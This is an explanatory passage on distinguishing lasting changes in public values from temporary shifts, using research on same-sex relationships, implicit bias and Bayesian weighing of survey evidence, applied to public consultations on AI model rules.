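Four years may be too short to show lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and points to growing evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the two sides of the debate reached different conclusions because they had asked whether people change rather than how much.

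People's answers can also change lastingly because the thing they are asked about has changed. The question with the highest φ was about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. Its φ was 0.95 in the panel where the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's time in office. People kept their new answers because they were judging a different president. Their answers about "AI" could likewise change lastingly because the products had changed.

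### Which positions gain ground

In 2019 Pontus Strimling and colleagues proposed a theory of which moral positions become more popular. Liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm and fairness, whereas arguments from authority, loyalty and purity appeal mostly to conservatives. A position with better harm and fairness arguments than the opposing position can therefore win over people on both sides. The Institute for Futures Studies' *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives same-sex marriage as an example. Its supporters appeal to fairness and its opponents to authority and purity, so support should rise quickly. On euthanasia and pornography both sides have strong arguments, so opinion should move more slowly.

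A position's argument advantage is how much better harm and fairness arguments fit it than its opposite. To measure it, the researchers show people a list of general arguments and ask them to tick every one that could justify their own position on an issue, then every one that could justify the opposite position. In 44 years of the General Social Survey, positions with a larger advantage gained support faster among both liberals and conservatives. The measure also seems to work across countries, since *Global directions of change in moral norms* found nearly identical argument advantages in Greece and the United States across 32 issues.

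Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published their predictions before the next round's data came out, because forecasting change is harder than explaining it afterwards. They got the direction right for two-thirds of the issues, compared with about half expected from guessing. The share rose to three-quarters when they left out issues affected by singular events.

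But the round they forecast seems to have been the one that moved to the web during the pandemic and missed many of the most religious Americans. That artefact alone would have made opinion look more liberal on many moral issues, the direction the theory usually predicts. The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage also goes against the theory, at least in the short run.

An organiser could measure the argument advantage of each proposed rule in the first round and record a prediction of which way opinion will shift. A later shift in that direction would be slightly more credible than one in the opposite direction. For the invented rule on refusing widely condemned requests, the prediction is not obvious, because people may cite harm as a reason to refuse and fairness to lawful users as a reason to help.

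### What people say and how quickly they respond

*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) tracked Americans' explicit and implicit attitudes to social groups, using more than 7.1 million tests taken on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020. For explicit attitudes, people stated how they felt. For implicit attitudes, they sorted words and images as fast as they could, and the test measured how much faster they paired good words with one group than with another.

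| Attitude | Fall in implicit bias, 2007–2020 |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 65% |
| Race | 26% |
| Skin tone | 25% |
| Age, disability and body weight | Little or none |

Explicit bias fell on all six subjects, by between 22% (age) and 98% (race). For sexuality, both explicit and response-time bias fell substantially, and the fall in response-time bias is unlikely to be due to people taking more care about what they say. For body weight, only stated attitudes improved. Some people may have learned to hide their prejudice, but others may sincerely reject a prejudice that still affects their response times, so a flat implicit measure doesn't rule out a sincere change in stated values.

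The website's visitors are volunteers, and their mix may change over time. Still, from 2017 to 2020 the trends largely continued as Charlesworth and Banaji would have forecast from the earlier data. Temporary reactions would not have continued in this way. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* reports that bias has since risen again, around the time Gallup's figures began to fall.

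The same website recorded a shift that did not last. According to *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*, implicit racial bias dropped right after the Black Lives Matter protests began and then rose over the rest of the year. An organiser who compared a round from earlier that spring with one from the first days of the protests would have seen what looked like a real change in values. A third round in the autumn would have shown bias rising again.

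### Signatures of lasting change

The rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships produced six patterns that an organiser can look for between consultations. Each pattern is evidence against some rival explanations but not others.

| Signature | In the case of same-sex relationships | Rival explanation it weakens | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shift is still there in a third round | Acceptance rose for nearly 30 years | Sampling error, reactions to a news event | A permanent change of method, new beliefs, a new referent |
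| Unchanged questions move the same way | The General Social Survey kept its question | New wording or answer options | Old words that have taken on a new meaning |
| Related questions move together | Views on relations, marriage and civil liberties all shifted | A peculiarity of one question | A different sample, or a habit of agreeing |
| Fresh respondents show it too | Most rounds drew new samples | Panel conditioning, selective drop-out | New recruits who differ from earlier ones |
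| Another method finds it | Face-to-face and telephone surveys and implicit tests agreed | Effects of one mode, platform or vendor | New beliefs, or news that reached everyone |
| Reasons or behaviour match | Many people said that knowing someone gay had changed their mind | Careless answers, changes in what people are willing to say | Reasons that people made up afterwards |

The signatures are least able to distinguish value change from new beliefs and new referents, because those also change people's answers in lasting ways, whatever the survey method. An organiser still needs fixed scenarios and questions about beliefs to rule them out. The reasons people give can also help. Someone who now supports refusals because "these tools can spend my money" is describing a new referent, while someone who says "I used to think it was none of the company's business" may have changed a value.

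The reasons people give for changing their minds can be wrong. In Pew's March 2013 poll, about a third of those who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay, and a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. They may have forgotten other influences or never noticed them. Behaviour is harder to invent, so it helps to compare it with what people say. If support for restraint rises and more users also choose a stricter setting when an assistant offers one, with the default and the menu unchanged, the two findings support each other.

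### Weighing the signatures

An organiser can combine several signatures with Bayes' rule. The odds of an event are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of one to four mean a probability of 20%. Each new piece of evidence changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if values changed / chance of the evidence if they did not)

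The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose agreement with the refusal rule has risen from 54% to 60%, and after seeing the rise the organiser puts the odds of real value change at one to four. The chances in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if values changed | Chance if they did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift between rounds one and two | – | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
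| The shift is still there in round three | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Related questions moved the same way | 75% | 25% | 3 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| A telephone survey of a random sample agrees | 60% | 20% | 3 | 9 to 2 | 82% |

It takes three signatures to pass the earlier threshold of 75%, which applies when a needless revision does three times the harm of neglect. Evidence against the change counts too. If the shift had disappeared in round three, the likelihood ratio would have been 20% over 60%, and the probability would have dropped from 20% to 8%.

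The probability also depends on the starting odds. With odds of one to nine, the same three signatures would give a probability of 67%. Vaisey and Kiley found that 16% of tests favoured updating, but this is a poor base rate because it includes any detectable updating over four years, however few people were responsible. The starting odds should also reflect how the organiser ran the rounds. They should be much lower for a shift that coincides with a new platform and a new sample than for one between two identical surveys.

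Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose the shift happened because the panel company recruited more cautious people before round two. Those people would still be on the panel in round three, and they would also answer related questions more cautiously. If the shift has persisted without a change in values, the chance that answers to related questions also shift might therefore be 60% instead of 25%. The second likelihood ratio would then fall from 3 to 1.25, and the final probability from 82% to 65%, which is below the threshold.

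The mistake grows when an organiser counts similar questions separately. Three related questions with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability from 20% to 87%, even though all the answers come from one questionnaire and one sample. The organiser would be safer treating them as a single piece of evidence and spending money on a check that could fail for different reasons, such as a separate random sample. The organiser should also write down the chances before seeing round three, because people can easily find a high ratio for evidence that supports a conclusion they already like.

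### Genuine changes that lack a signature

Values can change without leaving all six traces. A change as gradual as the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations is hard to detect between consecutive rounds. Comparing each new round with the first, or fitting a line through all of them, makes it easier to detect.

A change may also be limited to one group. The fall among Republicans would be easy to overlook in the national figure, and an equal rise among Democrats would have hidden it completely. Organisers can check a few groups named in advance, if the samples are large enough.

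Answers to related questions may stay the same because people have changed their minds about something narrow. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite research showing that Americans generally approved of legal rights for same-sex couples but remained largely opposed to informal privileges such as public displays of affection. Similarly, on the invented scale of restraint, only responses to the statement about reporting crimes changed. In such a case, the organiser should check whether several questions about reporting show the same change.

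A third round can mislead if values change twice. Someone may adopt a new conviction after round one, hold it for a time and lose it before round three, but their answers will look the same as a passing reaction. More frequent rounds would show how long the conviction lasted. The organiser must still decide how long counts as lasting, and might reasonably require more years for a rule that is hard to reverse than for one the developer can change overnight.
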